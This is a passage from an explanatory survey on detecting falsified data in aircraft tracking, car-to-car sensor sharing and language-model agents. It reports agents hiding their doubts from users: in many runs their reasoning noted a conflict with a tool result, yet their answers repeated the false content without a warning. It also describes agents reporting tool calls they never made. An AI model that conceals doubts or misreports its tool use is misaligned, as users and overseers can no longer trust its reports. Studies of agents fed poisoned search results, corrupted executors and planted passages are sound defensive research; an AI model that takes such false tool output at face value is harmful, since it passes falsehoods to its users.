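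They also propose a separate check on which receivers pick up each message, much like the later reception test on OpenSky data. Up to 40 per cent of ADS-B messages may be lost in heavy traffic, so the system evaluates unexpected and missing receptions over a whole track rather than individually.

Suppose four receivers cover a reported track of 50 messages, and each misses 40 per cent of them at random. Out of 200 possible receptions, about 80 should be missing, and for an aircraft reporting its true position the number would fall between roughly 66 and 94 about 95 per cent of the time. If 150 were missing, the aircraft would probably not be where it reported. Zero missing receptions would also be suspicious. Coordinated signals therefore have to reproduce the normal pattern of losses as well as the arrival times, and a defender who records only the messages that arrive cannot check that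 pattern.

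## Cars that share what their sensors see

An automated car waiting to turn left often can't see past a lorry that is waiting to turn the other way. If another automated car has a clear view of the road behind the lorry, it can send the first car its sensor data by radio. This is called collaborative perception. The first car then acts on measurements it did not make, much as a controller without radar acts on the positions that aircraft report.

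As in aviation, a digital signature doesn't show whether the data is true. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) considers an attacker who controls one of the participating cars and can alter its data before the car signs and sends it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues, who wrote the paper, presented a defence at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, and later researchers have used it as a standard comparison.

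### Raw data, features and lists of objects

The usual sensor is a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. Cars can share the raw points from each scan, which gives the receiver the most detail but uses a lot of bandwidth. They can also share feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network calculates from the scan as a step towards recognising objects. The most compact option is a list of detected objects, with a box marking the position and size of each, but *CP-uniGuard* (2025) notes that sharing only these final results makes them less certain.

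In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a dishonest car's attempts to add a fake object to a list succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time. Attempts to leave out a real object succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time, because any honest car that saw the object still listed it.

When cars share raw data or feature maps, the receiving car combines everyone's data before it looks for objects, so one car's false data can outweigh data from honest cars about the same spot. Attacks on this kind of sharing succeeded in adding or removing a chosen object 86 to 99 per cent of the time.

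### Comparing maps of free space

In the defence, each car draws a map that divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown space. Along any line from the lidar, space is free up to the first object, occupied at the object and unknown behind it. The car also marks everything more than about 50 m away as unknown, because the laser points are too sparse there.

Suppose car A is behind the lorry and can't see a certain spot on the road. Car B is honest, but car C may not be. The table shows what their maps could contain for that spot.

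| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C invents a car, and B can see the spot | Unknown | Free | Occupied |
| C hides a real car, and B can see the spot | Unknown | Occupied | Free |
| C invents a car, and B can't see the spot | Unknown | Unknown | Occupied |
| C truthfully reports a car that only C can see | Unknown | Unknown | Occupied |

The first two rows contain contradictions, which raise an alarm. The last two rows are identical, so comparing the maps can't tell them apart. A report from the only car with a view is the most useful kind because it tells the other cars something they couldn't find out themselves, but for the same reason they can't check it.

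C can send a truthful map with false sensor data, so that its map doesn't contradict the others. A second check therefore compares the merged map with the objects the receiving car finally detects. No detected object should overlap free space, and every occupied area on the road should contain a detected object. If C's false data makes A detect a car where B's map shows free road, this check exposes the conflict.

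The residual is the area where the maps conflict. The system ignores small conflicts because honest cars' maps never match perfectly. When two other cars disagree, the merged map marks the disputed area as unknown. A dishonest car could exploit this by contradicting honest cars' maps until most of the merged map is unknown. But the receiving car always trusts its own map, so it keeps at least the protection that map provides. It detected 70 to 78 per cent of false objects using only its own map, and 80 to 85 per cent using everyone's. The false objects included mistakes by the detection software as well as attacks.

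### Detection rates and false alarms

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on 300 simulated scenes with an added object and 300 with a removed one. Each scene had three to five connected cars, one of them dishonest, and the target was within 30 m of the victim.

The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 91.5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. In the detailed results, however, the defence detected only 81 to 84 per cent of targeted attacks, with false-alarm rates between 2.0 and 5.6 per cent. It caught every instance of an older attack that filled the scene with dozens of false objects.

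Over 80 per cent of the false alarms were about places 60 m or more from any honest car, where driving decisions are less urgent. The false-alarm rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for cars, because even a small mapping error is large compared with a person.

The researchers also recorded eight scenarios with three real cars at Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan. In one, a false car appeared in the victim's blind spot during a right turn, and a second honest car with a view of that spot exposed it at a distance of 15 m. In another, the attacker hid a car approaching from behind as the victim pulled out of a parking space. The check warned of the potential collision 2.1 seconds ahead. In the other scenarios, it warned at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking.

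### Blind spots and small shifts

The check can work only if at least one honest car sees the place being checked. Zhang and colleagues considered this a small problem at close range, because maps from honest cars covered 95.6 per cent of the space within 30 m of the victim and 99.9 per cent within 10 m. But an attacker may deliberately choose a place in the 4.4 per cent left uncovered within 30 m.

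Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, tested an attacker who looks for these gaps. The attacker reduced detection of added objects from 83.5 to 32 per cent. The maps that cars exchange to defend themselves help the attacker, because they show which places no honest car can see. Aviation has a similar problem when a network publishes its receivers' locations, but an operator can keep those secret, whereas cars that check each other's maps have to reveal what they can see.

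Removed objects were still fairly easy to detect, at 78.2 per cent, because an attacker can't choose where a real car is and an honest car can often see it. Keeping a false object in place for three more frames also raised its detection rate to 63 per cent, probably because each frame gives honest cars another chance to see the spot.

A dishonest car can also make a real car appear slightly out of place. An invented car covers about 10 m² of road that should be free. If a real car 4 m long appears half a metre to one side, the false part is a strip of 2 m². *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives the check's threshold as about 2.7 m², so the check would not flag that strip.

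The table collects the results of both retests of the map check.

| False data | Detected | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Object removed | 90.1% | Tao and colleagues |
| Object added | 83.5% | Tao and colleagues |
| Object removed, with place and time chosen to avoid detection | 78.2% | Tao and colleagues |
| Object added, with place and time chosen to avoid detection | 32.0% | Tao and colleagues |
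| Car shifted by 0.5 to 2 m, simulated data | 47–73% | Zhang, Zhang and Mao |
| Car shifted by 0.5 to 2 m, real road data | 21.5% | Zhang, Zhang and Mao |
| Car shifted by less than 0.5 m | 4.6% | Zhang, Zhang and Mao |

The real road data gave worse results partly because the maps disagreed a lot even without an attack.

A half-metre position error is trivial for an airliner but can put a car in the wrong lane. In driving simulations, shifts of up to half a metre per frame made the victim car brake unnecessarily on 9 of 12 clear roads. In 4 of 10 other runs, the shifts delayed its braking for a real obstacle.

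Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a narrower check, which they describe as "not an assured cure". The car first picks out objects that could affect its planned path, then looks for any whose position in the combined data differs from what its own sensors show. It compares the cars' feature maps only around those objects, where a small change stands out. This caught 58 to 84 per cent of the attacks in simulated driving scenarios and 49 to 53 per cent in real data, with the false alarm rate set at 5 per cent. The map check caught no more than about 13 per cent of the same attacks. The new check's success depends partly on how strongly the attacker alters the data. It caught only 9 to 15 per cent of a weaker version of the attack, which also succeeded less often in moving the object.

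### Several dishonest cars

One honest car with a clear view can contradict any number of dishonest ones, but honest cars need a majority to outvote them, as with aircraft receivers. Zhang and colleagues accept that voting may fail to identify the attackers where most cars aren't honest. In their tests, a second attacker lowered the detection rate by an average of 5 per cent, mainly because there were fewer maps from honest cars.

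Defences that judge a car by how closely its data matches other cars' data have more trouble with several attackers than with one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *GLST* that dishonest cars can form a "pseudo-consensus", in which their data agrees well enough to raise their trust scores. A defence that relies mainly on one measure of agreement, such as the older LUCIA, may then trust the attackers too much.

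The defence proposed by He and colleagues also compares local details and the layout of the scene with the receiving car's own view, which the attackers can't alter. They measured detection accuracy by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the system finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. With four attackers, their defence kept average precision at 0.69 under a lenient rule for how closely a detected box must match the real object. Defences that used a single measure of agreement did far worse.

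Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, assume that even the receiving car's own data may be false. They check new data against the previous frame, because the scene changes little in a fraction of a second. In normal driving, the similarity between frames was about 0.8, and under attack it rarely exceeded 0.3.

For each frame, the program splits the cars into two groups, detects objects using each group's data, and compares both results with the last good frame. If a result matches, the program credits every car in that group. Each car that sends false data roughly halves the chance that a random group contains no such cars, so with *k* of them, about 1/2ᵏ of the results match. If a quarter of the results match, there are probably two cars sending false data, and the program flags the cars it has never credited.

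In tests with five cars, the defence identified every attacking car, even when four of the five were attacking. It wrongly flagged at most 6 per cent of the other cars. With two attacking cars, one type of attack cut average precision from 0.81 to 0.17, below the 0.56 that a car achieved on its own. The defence raised it to 0.69.

The method assumes that the first frame is correct, so it starts with a trusted source and does not refute the counting argument. It also needs an attack to change much of the scene in order to detect it. The similarity measure is the number of matching objects divided by the number of distinct objects across the two frames. If 20 objects match and an attacker adds one, the similarity is 20/21, or 0.95, so a single invented car would probably go unnoticed.

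These results don't show how well the defences would work against attackers who coordinate closely. The attackers in *GLST* act independently. Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested up to three attackers who moved the same car, also independently, and found that the third added little. A harder test would have two cars report the same nonexistent object in the same place and send matching maps to support it. An honest car with a clear view could still contradict them, but the receiver would have two reports supporting the object and only one against it.

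### Trust built up over time

A car can also keep a record of how reliable the others have been. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) describes a system that estimates how much to trust each car and each tracked object, and updates both estimates as new data arrives.

An attacker can exploit a car's record of accuracy by reporting nearly everything correctly. A car that reports 24 objects correctly in every frame and hides the 25th is right 96 per cent of the time, however long others watch it. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore keep a separate score for each car's reports about each suspicious object, and use the lowest score to limit trust in the car. They check each report only against evidence from other cars.

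Their system can be strict about persistent errors near the cars, because most honest errors in their data were more than 50 m away and brief. It separated attackers from honest cars better than MATE did. But they tested it with one dishonest car. Several dishonest cars could support each other's reports, because the system would count each car's reports as outside evidence for the others.

Trust scores can also penalize the wrong car. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026), the same group showed that an attacker could place physical objects that honest cars perceive differently. The system then attributed the disagreement to one of the honest cars and could exclude it. Leaving disputed areas out of the trust calculation cut the attack's success by 35 to 100 per cent. But a persistent lie about one object also creates a disputed area, so this remedy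 could discard evidence that the separate scores are meant to preserve.

### Moving witnesses and little time

As in aircraft tracking, geometry can be used to predict what an honest observer should see. A car with a clear view of a spot should see either an object or empty road there. *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) uses this to check whether a reported object is within the reporting car's field of view and whether different cars' reports contradict each other.

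As with silent ADS-B receivers, a car's failure to see a reported object is evidence against the report only if the car should have seen it. *GCP* (2025) warns that a simple comparison can mistake a true report of something in the receiving car's blind spot for an attack. Its method therefore gives less weight to disagreements about areas that car sees poorly.

An operator can survey the positions of fixed ground receivers in advance, but cars move, and their lidars scan at different moments. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 m in 100 milliseconds, which can make the maps from two honest cars contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by estimating how each object is moving. When they added timing errors to the data, the correction raised detection of false objects from 35 to 60 per cent.

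The cars must also know their own positions. Random position errors of up to 20 cm reduced detection by only about 3 percentage points, but the study excludes GPS spoofing. If false satellite signals moved an honest car's estimated position by several metres, its map could contradict the other cars' maps. Cars that all rely on satellite navigation therefore share a dependence, as do the aircraft and ground stations described earlier.

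A check in a car has to decide much faster than an aircraft check, which can often wait for dozens of messages. The map check takes 92 ms, just within the 100 ms between lidar scans. At ten scans a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per scan would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. Waiting for several alarms in a row, as some aircraft checks do, would use up some of the 1.5 to 2 seconds of warning seen at Mcity.

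Even when an alarm is correct, it is hard to decide how the car should respond. If it brakes whenever the data conflicts, an attacker can stop it by creating conflicts. It could ignore the other cars' data where its own sensors have a good view, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao say that doing this reliably without missing hidden objects is an open problem.

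## Language-model agents given false tool results

A car can check false data from another car against its own lidar, but a language model that receives a false search result usually has only what it learned in training to check it against. That knowledge can provide an independent check, because an attacker who changes a search result can't change what the model has already learned. But it may be out of date, and it helps only if the agent compares it with the result.

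Yang and colleagues tested whether agents make this comparison without being told to. They gave 14 models three tools: web search to find answers to 418 factual questions, a sub-agent (a second language model working for the first) to write five-sentence summaries of papers and novels, and a code executor to run the agent's programs for 300 arithmetic problems.

The false search results gave an answer that was outdated or easy to confuse with the right one. Each false summary misstated one main claim. The code executor printed numbers between half and twice their true size, with the wrong sign in half the problems.

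The adoption rate is the share of runs with false tool content in which the agent repeats that content in its final answer. The override rate is the same share, but only for questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. Agents search for things they don't know, so a high adoption rate is not always a fault. The override rate is a better test of cross-checking because it covers cases in which the model could have rejected the false result.

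| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

For example, all 14 models correctly identified Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After receiving altered search results, several instead named Albert II, a monkey.

Agents rejected many results that were obviously wrong. When the search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, they adopted it only 12.6 per cent of the time. They adopted an invented name or an absurd number or date 36.9 per cent of the time. In arithmetic, they adopted 56 per cent of false results with the right sign but only 15 per cent of those with the wrong sign. They were much better at catching errors in additions than in logarithms. Agents therefore seem to check results roughly, but they often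 accept a false answer of the right kind. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models more often adopt an error that matches an answer they already find plausible.

The arithmetic results are the hardest to excuse because the models could work out the answers themselves. The four GPT models solved 85 to 94 per cent of the problems without the tool, but abandoned about half or more of their correct answers when the tool returned a different one. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on only 7 per cent of problems and Muse Glimmer on 5 per cent, though both still adopted many false search results.

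Six of the models also received the same false numbers as a statement from the user. They adopted 1.8 per cent of the numbers from the user and 40.2 per cent of those from the code executor. The instructions explain some of the difference, because the prompt in the executor tests told the models to use the executor. But the models could evidently check these sums, and mostly did when the number came from the user. They accepted false search results about as often from the user as from the search tool.

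### Stronger models and harder tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the search test with four stronger models on 90 of the questions.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These override rates are lower than the average of 56.4 per cent in the main test, but they come from a single run with few questions. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 14 to 55 per cent. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, may do better.

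Agents relied most on the tool when a sub-agent had read a long document for them. In this setting they adopted 94.7 per cent of false claims, with an override rate of 91.9 per cent. These figures look worse than they are, because many of the correct answers the agents gave up were probably guesses. The questions had four options, so guessing would get 25 per cent right, and without the report the models got only 40 per cent right. It is reasonable to abandon a guess when another agent has read the document.

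In another test, agents had to look up a fact with one tool and use it in a calculation with another. When both tools returned correct results, the agents got over 98 per cent of the tasks right. When both returned wrong results, accuracy fell to 26.2 per cent for agents using a sub-agent and a code executor, and to 19.8 per cent for agents using search and a code executor.

Having two tools gave the agents no extra protection because each tool did a different step, so the result of one could not be checked against the result of the other. That check is possible with two detectors that classify the same network traffic. In the search version, agents adopted 62.6 per cent of the false facts and 52.7 per cent of the false calculations. If those errors were independent, agents would avoid both about 18 per cent of the time (0.374 × 0.473), close to the accuracy Yang and colleagues measured.

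### Doubts that don't reach the user

Agents often detected that something was wrong. They tended to make more tool calls when the results were false, especially with the code executor. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. In the arithmetic runs where these models went on to give the false answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 and 96 per cent of runs, and included the correct value in 73 and 64 per cent.

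The agents had found the equivalent of a large residual in the aircraft check, but they rarely warned the user. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2 per cent of the answers that repeated false content warned that the tool might be wrong. Without Muse Glimmer, which gave a warning in about half of such search answers, the figure was 1.5 per cent.

The GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, in 4 to 15 per cent of such runs. But their provider releases only summaries of their reasoning, and the full reasoning may mention conflicts more often.

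A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on three models' activations, recorded just after the models received a result from the code executor. It distinguished correct results from false ones almost perfectly, even though the models had accepted both. An operator with access to a model's activations might be able to build an alarm this way. However, the classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of arithmetic error, so it may not recognise a false web page.

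In these experiments, calling the tool again did little to expose false results. Every search for a given question could return the same false answer, and the code executor multiplied every printed number in a given problem by the same factor. An agent that repeated a calculation would get the same wrong result and might take it as confirmation. It would have learned more by testing the code executor against a known value, as pilots and engineers do with instruments. If it had printed the number 1, the output would have been the factor.

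### Asking agents to check

Yang and colleagues then added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. Under "Compare", the agent had to compare the result with what it already knew. Under "Verify", it had to use a substantially different query to look for independent evidence if the two conflicted. Under "Disclose", it had to report conflicting evidence to the user. The table gives adoption of wrong tool results and, for search and summaries, accuracy when the results were right. With a correct code executor, accuracy was at least 99.8 per cent under every instruction.

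| Measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, web search | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Adoption, sub-agent | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Adoption, code executor | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |
| Accuracy, web search | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Accuracy, sub-agent | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |

"Compare" reduced adoption most in search and summaries, but it also made agents reject more correct results. The accuracy of one model, Qwen3-30B, fell from 90.7 to 71.5 per cent when its search results were correct. Rejecting a correct result is equivalent to a false alarm, and it is most likely when the world has changed since the model was trained. Yang and colleagues prefer "Verify" because it reduced adoption with almost no loss of accuracy.

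The search test probably understates how useful "Verify" could be. When an agent rephrased its query, the experiment altered the new results too, so the agent had little chance of finding an accurate source. On the real web, where one page may be false and others right, a second search could expose the error.

When search results were labelled "low reliability" and the prompt told agents to consider the label, their adoption of false results fell from 75.4 to 70.3 per cent. Naming the source made less difference, with agents adopting 72.4 per cent of false results labelled Wikipedia and 71.1 per cent of those labelled X. Without the instruction to consider them, no label had a significant effect on average. An attacker who controls the tool could also label false results as reliable.

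Further training did not help much either. At best, one of the four main methods reduced adoption by about 5 percentage points in one model, which also became slightly less accurate when the search results were right.

### Signed records of tool calls

Agents can also misreport what a tool returned, or report a call they never made. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system that catches these errors. The software that runs the tools makes a signed record of each call, including a fingerprint of the output, the number of results and key facts such as names or prices. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a record. The system then compares the agent's answer with the records.

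In a test with 1,800 prepared answers, it caught 94.2 per cent of invented tool calls and 87.6 per cent of wrong counts. It wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the answers that contained no errors.

Like the signatures proposed for aircraft, these records prove where a result came from but not that it is true. Basu states this limit and warns that an attacker who controls a tool could get false answers marked "Fully Verified". In the test, 98.7 per cent of claims with that mark were correct, and most of the errors came from wrong data in the tool itself. That figure would have been much lower if an attacker had supplied the data.

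*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that checks whether the agent's next action fits the user's request. An action can pass this check even if the fact returned by the tool is false.

### Several false passages among ten

A search usually returns several pages, which an agent could compare with one another. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents that used ten retrieved passages to judge whether claims from a fact-checking dataset were true. The error rate is the share of wrong verdicts, excluding cases in which the agent declined to give one.

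| False passages out of ten | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% |
| 1 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 57.9% |

The jump from none to one is striking because the nine honest passages would win a simple vote against the one false passage. Some of the honest passages probably had little bearing on the claim, whereas the attacker wrote the false one specifically to address it, so the agent may have had one clear statement against one or two vague ones.

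False passages written in the neutral tone of a news agency produced more errors (54.8 per cent) than formal ones full of citations (42.4 per cent) or ones written as rumours (36.9 per cent). Filtering out sensational text would therefore miss the most effective passages.

The five models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, were already old when the paper appeared in April 2026. Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with five false passages on newer models. The newer models' average error rate was 42.5 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent for the older group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 26.3 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the highest, at 52.4 per cent.

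These agents also had no independent source to consult, though they could look for inconsistencies or express doubt. The experiment therefore measures how well models judge a mixture of true and false passages. An agent that can reach evidence outside the attacker's control might do better.

An agent that looks up a paper's citations to confirm it gets no independent evidence if the same attacker wrote the cited papers. In a separate test, Zhan and colleagues added fake papers that cited one another to a database of real ones. The newer models followed references into these loops in 73 per cent of runs on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was best at resisting false passages, did so in 58 per cent.

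### Answering from each passage separately

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers a question using documents it has just retrieved. When the model reads all the passages together, one persuasive falsehood can affect how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage alone and then combines the answers. It was the first defence for generated text with a mathematical guarantee.

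Suppose a search for the year a bridge opened returns ten genuine pages. An agent that reads each page separately finds that six give 1932, one mistakenly gives 1930 and three don't mention the year. If an attacker gets false pages giving 1930 into the top ten, each one pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine page. In the worst case, every page pushed out gave 1932. The vote is then five to two for 1932 with one false page and four to three with two, but with three false pages 1930 wins four to three.

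In general, let *w* and *u* be the votes for the leading and second answers among the honest pages that remain, and let *k′* be the number of false pages. The leading answer is certain to win if

*w* − *u* > *k′*

This is the majority rule from the discussion of coordinated transmitters, adjusted for honest sources that are silent or mistaken.

Real answers are harder to count than years, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer. RobustRAG picks out the keywords in each answer and counts each keyword only once per answer, so repeating a word doesn't give a false page more votes. It keeps the keywords that appear in enough answers and asks the model to answer the question from those words alone. To check whether a question is safe, the researchers work out every set of keywords that an attacker could make RobustRAG keep and examine the worst answer that results.

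On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent correctly without an attack, slightly more than the 69 per cent for ordinary retrieval. It was guaranteed to answer 38 per cent of the questions correctly whatever the false page contained. In tests with known attacks, RobustRAG cut the attackers' success rate from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent.

The guarantee requires that the number of false passages be limited and that useful honest passages outnumber them. Xiang and colleagues tested mainly one false passage in ten. They argue that this is realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to capture most of the top results. RobustRAG should therefore work best in the condition Zhan and colleagues tested with one false passage. With five false passages out of ten, honest passages can at most equal them in number, so there would be no guarantee.

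Reading passages separately also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from two of them. RobustRAG can put passages into groups, but one false passage can then spoil the answer from its whole group. With ten passages in five pairs, three false ones in different pairs would spoil three of the five answers.

### Later versions of the defence

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also uses each document's search rank or other signs of reliability when it selects and weighs documents. This could help when honest pages are in the minority but rank higher. Xiang and colleagues had ignored rank because attackers can manipulate it. Rank is useful evidence when the search engine makes it harder for an attacker to raise a page's rank than to publish more pages.

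*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several small groups of retrieved passages and combines the results. Its guarantee depends on most groups containing no false passage. In its standard test, it retrieves eight passages, one of them false, and draws groups of three. Of the 56 possible groups, 35 contain no false passage. With two false passages, that number falls to 20, less than half, so this guarantee, too, covers only a small number of false passages.

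*ShieldRAG* (2026) filters the retrieved documents and generates possible answers from those that remain. It then runs a new search about each answer and combines the results with the model's own knowledge. If an attacker has planted false pages only for the original question, the later searches may find genuine ones. The paper does not test an attacker who also plants false pages for the later searches, and leaves that case for future work. Such an attacker would resemble the one with coordinated transmitters.

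### Pages that copy one another

An assumed limit on the number of false passages is less reassuring if one false report can produce many of them. News outlets reprint agency stories, share articles with sister papers and publish press releases. An attacker who deceives one reporter can therefore get the same false story onto ten pages, even if every outlet that reprints it is honest.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English news articles published between 2017 and 2019. They found that 18.9 per cent were close copies of an article from another outlet. The real share is probably higher, because they had only about 28 per cent of the full collection and would have missed many copies in the rest. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, the most common reason for the match was a shared agency story (52 pairs), followed by outlets with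 the same owner (40). Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

They then asked four models to judge false claims about invented people, so the models could not check the claims from memory. The table shows how often each model accepted a false claim.

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
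|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation even with a note instructing them not to. The increases for the Gemini models were not statistically significant, and Gemini Flash already accepted a single report nearly every time. Gemini Pro overcorrected when given the note, rejecting every claim, including true ones. It had accepted 64 per cent of the false claims when it saw a single report, and should have accepted about as many if it had counted the copies as one source. These are not current frontier models, so the figures are a better guide to the kinds of mistake than to how often today's best models make them.

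Identical text can also lower a model's acceptance rate. Rival news organisations would not normally publish the same words, and when the three copies appeared under the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55 per cent instead of 90 per cent.

Answering from each passage separately makes copying harder to detect, because the model never receives two identical passages together. A system that uses this defence should therefore look for copies first and count each group of copies as one vote.

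### How well a system can find copies

Metales and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which a model learned from a stream of news reports. When the judge was shown only one report from each group of copies, the share of copied lies it accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. The average loss of true claims was at most 4.2 points.

Counting groups without a judge worked badly. Their detector recognised 92 per cent of lightly edited copies, but an attacker who sends ten copies needs it to miss only one. That copy then looks like a second source, which happens with probability

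1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

In the simulation, a rule that required two separate sources accepted 57 per cent of the copied lies. It also rejected half of the true claims, because only one source had reported them. Collaborative cars face the same problem when only one of them can see a hazard.

The detector found none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded, so the researchers built another test. It counts how many of the names, dates and figures in a later report are missing from the earlier one. Independent reporting usually adds new details, such as another witness, while a rewrite mostly keeps the original ones. The test caught 91 per cent of the rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. It still caught 74 per cent of rewrites when the model added invented details.

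But it caught only 17 per cent of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add material of their own. A mistake in a news agency's story can therefore still look as if several newsrooms had confirmed it.

The researchers also ran both detectors on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Phi4 had accepted between 57 and 67 per cent of the false claims. When given one report from each group, it accepted 9 per cent of those spread by copying, 14 per cent of those in rewrites and 34 per cent of those in rewrites with invented details.

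### When counting each source once loses evidence

Two reports from the same source can contain different errors. For example, two journalists may take separate notes at the same press conference, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes but not the speaker's. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measures the effect of prompting a model to count each source only once in such cases.

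In their test, each report is right 65 per cent of the time. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide, depending on how closely their errors are correlated. The last column assumes that the claim was equally likely to be true or false before the reports.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
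|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Counting the source once always gives 65 per cent, which is right only for exact copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases with uncorrelated errors. Both models had been very close to the correct probability without the instruction, but with it their typical error was about 21 percentage points, almost all of it due to the rule.

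The instruction sometimes helped weaker models. With it, Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse when the errors were uncorrelated but better when the reports were exact copies. An operator therefore needs to test the instruction on each model and kind of source. The prompts also specified how strongly the reports depended on one another, which an agent reading web pages would have to work out for itself. So the strongest models' good results show that they can do the calculation, but not that they would recognise copied news.

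Metales and colleagues had no solution for sources that coordinate on a lie without copying each other. In their simulation, two such sources got every lie past the rule requiring two sources. Phi4 accepted 60 per cent of these lies, and removing copies made no difference because there were none.

Agents that consult each other can also depend on the same model family, document collection or tool. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns that three such agents may provide much less evidence than their three separate messages appear to. A second agent's answer is stronger evidence if that agent searches different sources.

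## An agent weighing four detectors, up to three of them corrupted

Security teams run several programs that watch a network for attacks, and most of the alarms these programs raise are false. An AI agent that sorts the alarms normally sees the programs' reports, not the traffic itself. The agent may know general facts from training, but it knows nothing about a particular connection between two computers, so it can only weigh the reports against each other or against another record of the traffic. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, by Yuchen Zhang of Northeastern University, measures what such an agent does when several programs give the same wrong answer.

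### The detectors and the corruption

Each test case is a flow, a record of one connection described by 82 measurements. The agent classifies the flow as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack: denial of service (DoS), which overloads a server; distributed denial of service (DDoS), which overloads it from many computers at once; port scanning; password guessing; and botnet traffic. It can also abstain and pass the flow to a human analyst. The flows come from a laboratory dataset made in 2017.

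Four detectors report on every flow, each with a stated confidence.

| Detector | What it reports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Harmless, or the kind of attack | 99.997% |
| XGBoost | Harmless, or the kind of attack | 99.998% |
| Small decision tree, standing in for hand-written rules | Harmless, or the kind of attack | 99.3% |
| Isolation forest | Harmless or anomalous | 81.3% |

The detectors would do worse on a real network. Zhang divided the flows at random, so the training data and the test data contain flows from the same attacks, none of which lasted more than seven hours.

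Zhang corrupted a detector by replacing its report, without changing the traffic. The false report labeled an attack as harmless, or a harmless flow as one of the five attacks. All the corrupted detectors gave the same wrong answer, with the confidence they normally have when they are right. Under persistent corruption, the same detectors stayed corrupted for a whole block of flows, as a compromised program would. Under sporadic corruption, the set of corrupted detectors changed from flow to flow. The figures below are for persistent corruption unless noted, and they count abstentions as errors.

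| Corrupted detectors | Majority vote | Qwen-7B agent | Llama-8B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 1 | 71% | 72% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 29% | 16% |
| 3 | 0% | 7% | 0% |

Majority vote does surprisingly badly with one corrupted detector, given that the other three should outvote it. The isolation forest is probably the reason. If it mistakes an attack for harmless traffic while another detector is corrupted, the vote splits two to two between "harmless" and the attack, and the program breaks the tie at random. A vote weighted by each detector's reported confidence was right 99 per cent of the time with one corrupted detector, but 45 per cent with two and zero with three. An attacker who controls a detector also controls the confidence it reports.

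### Agents that count tools

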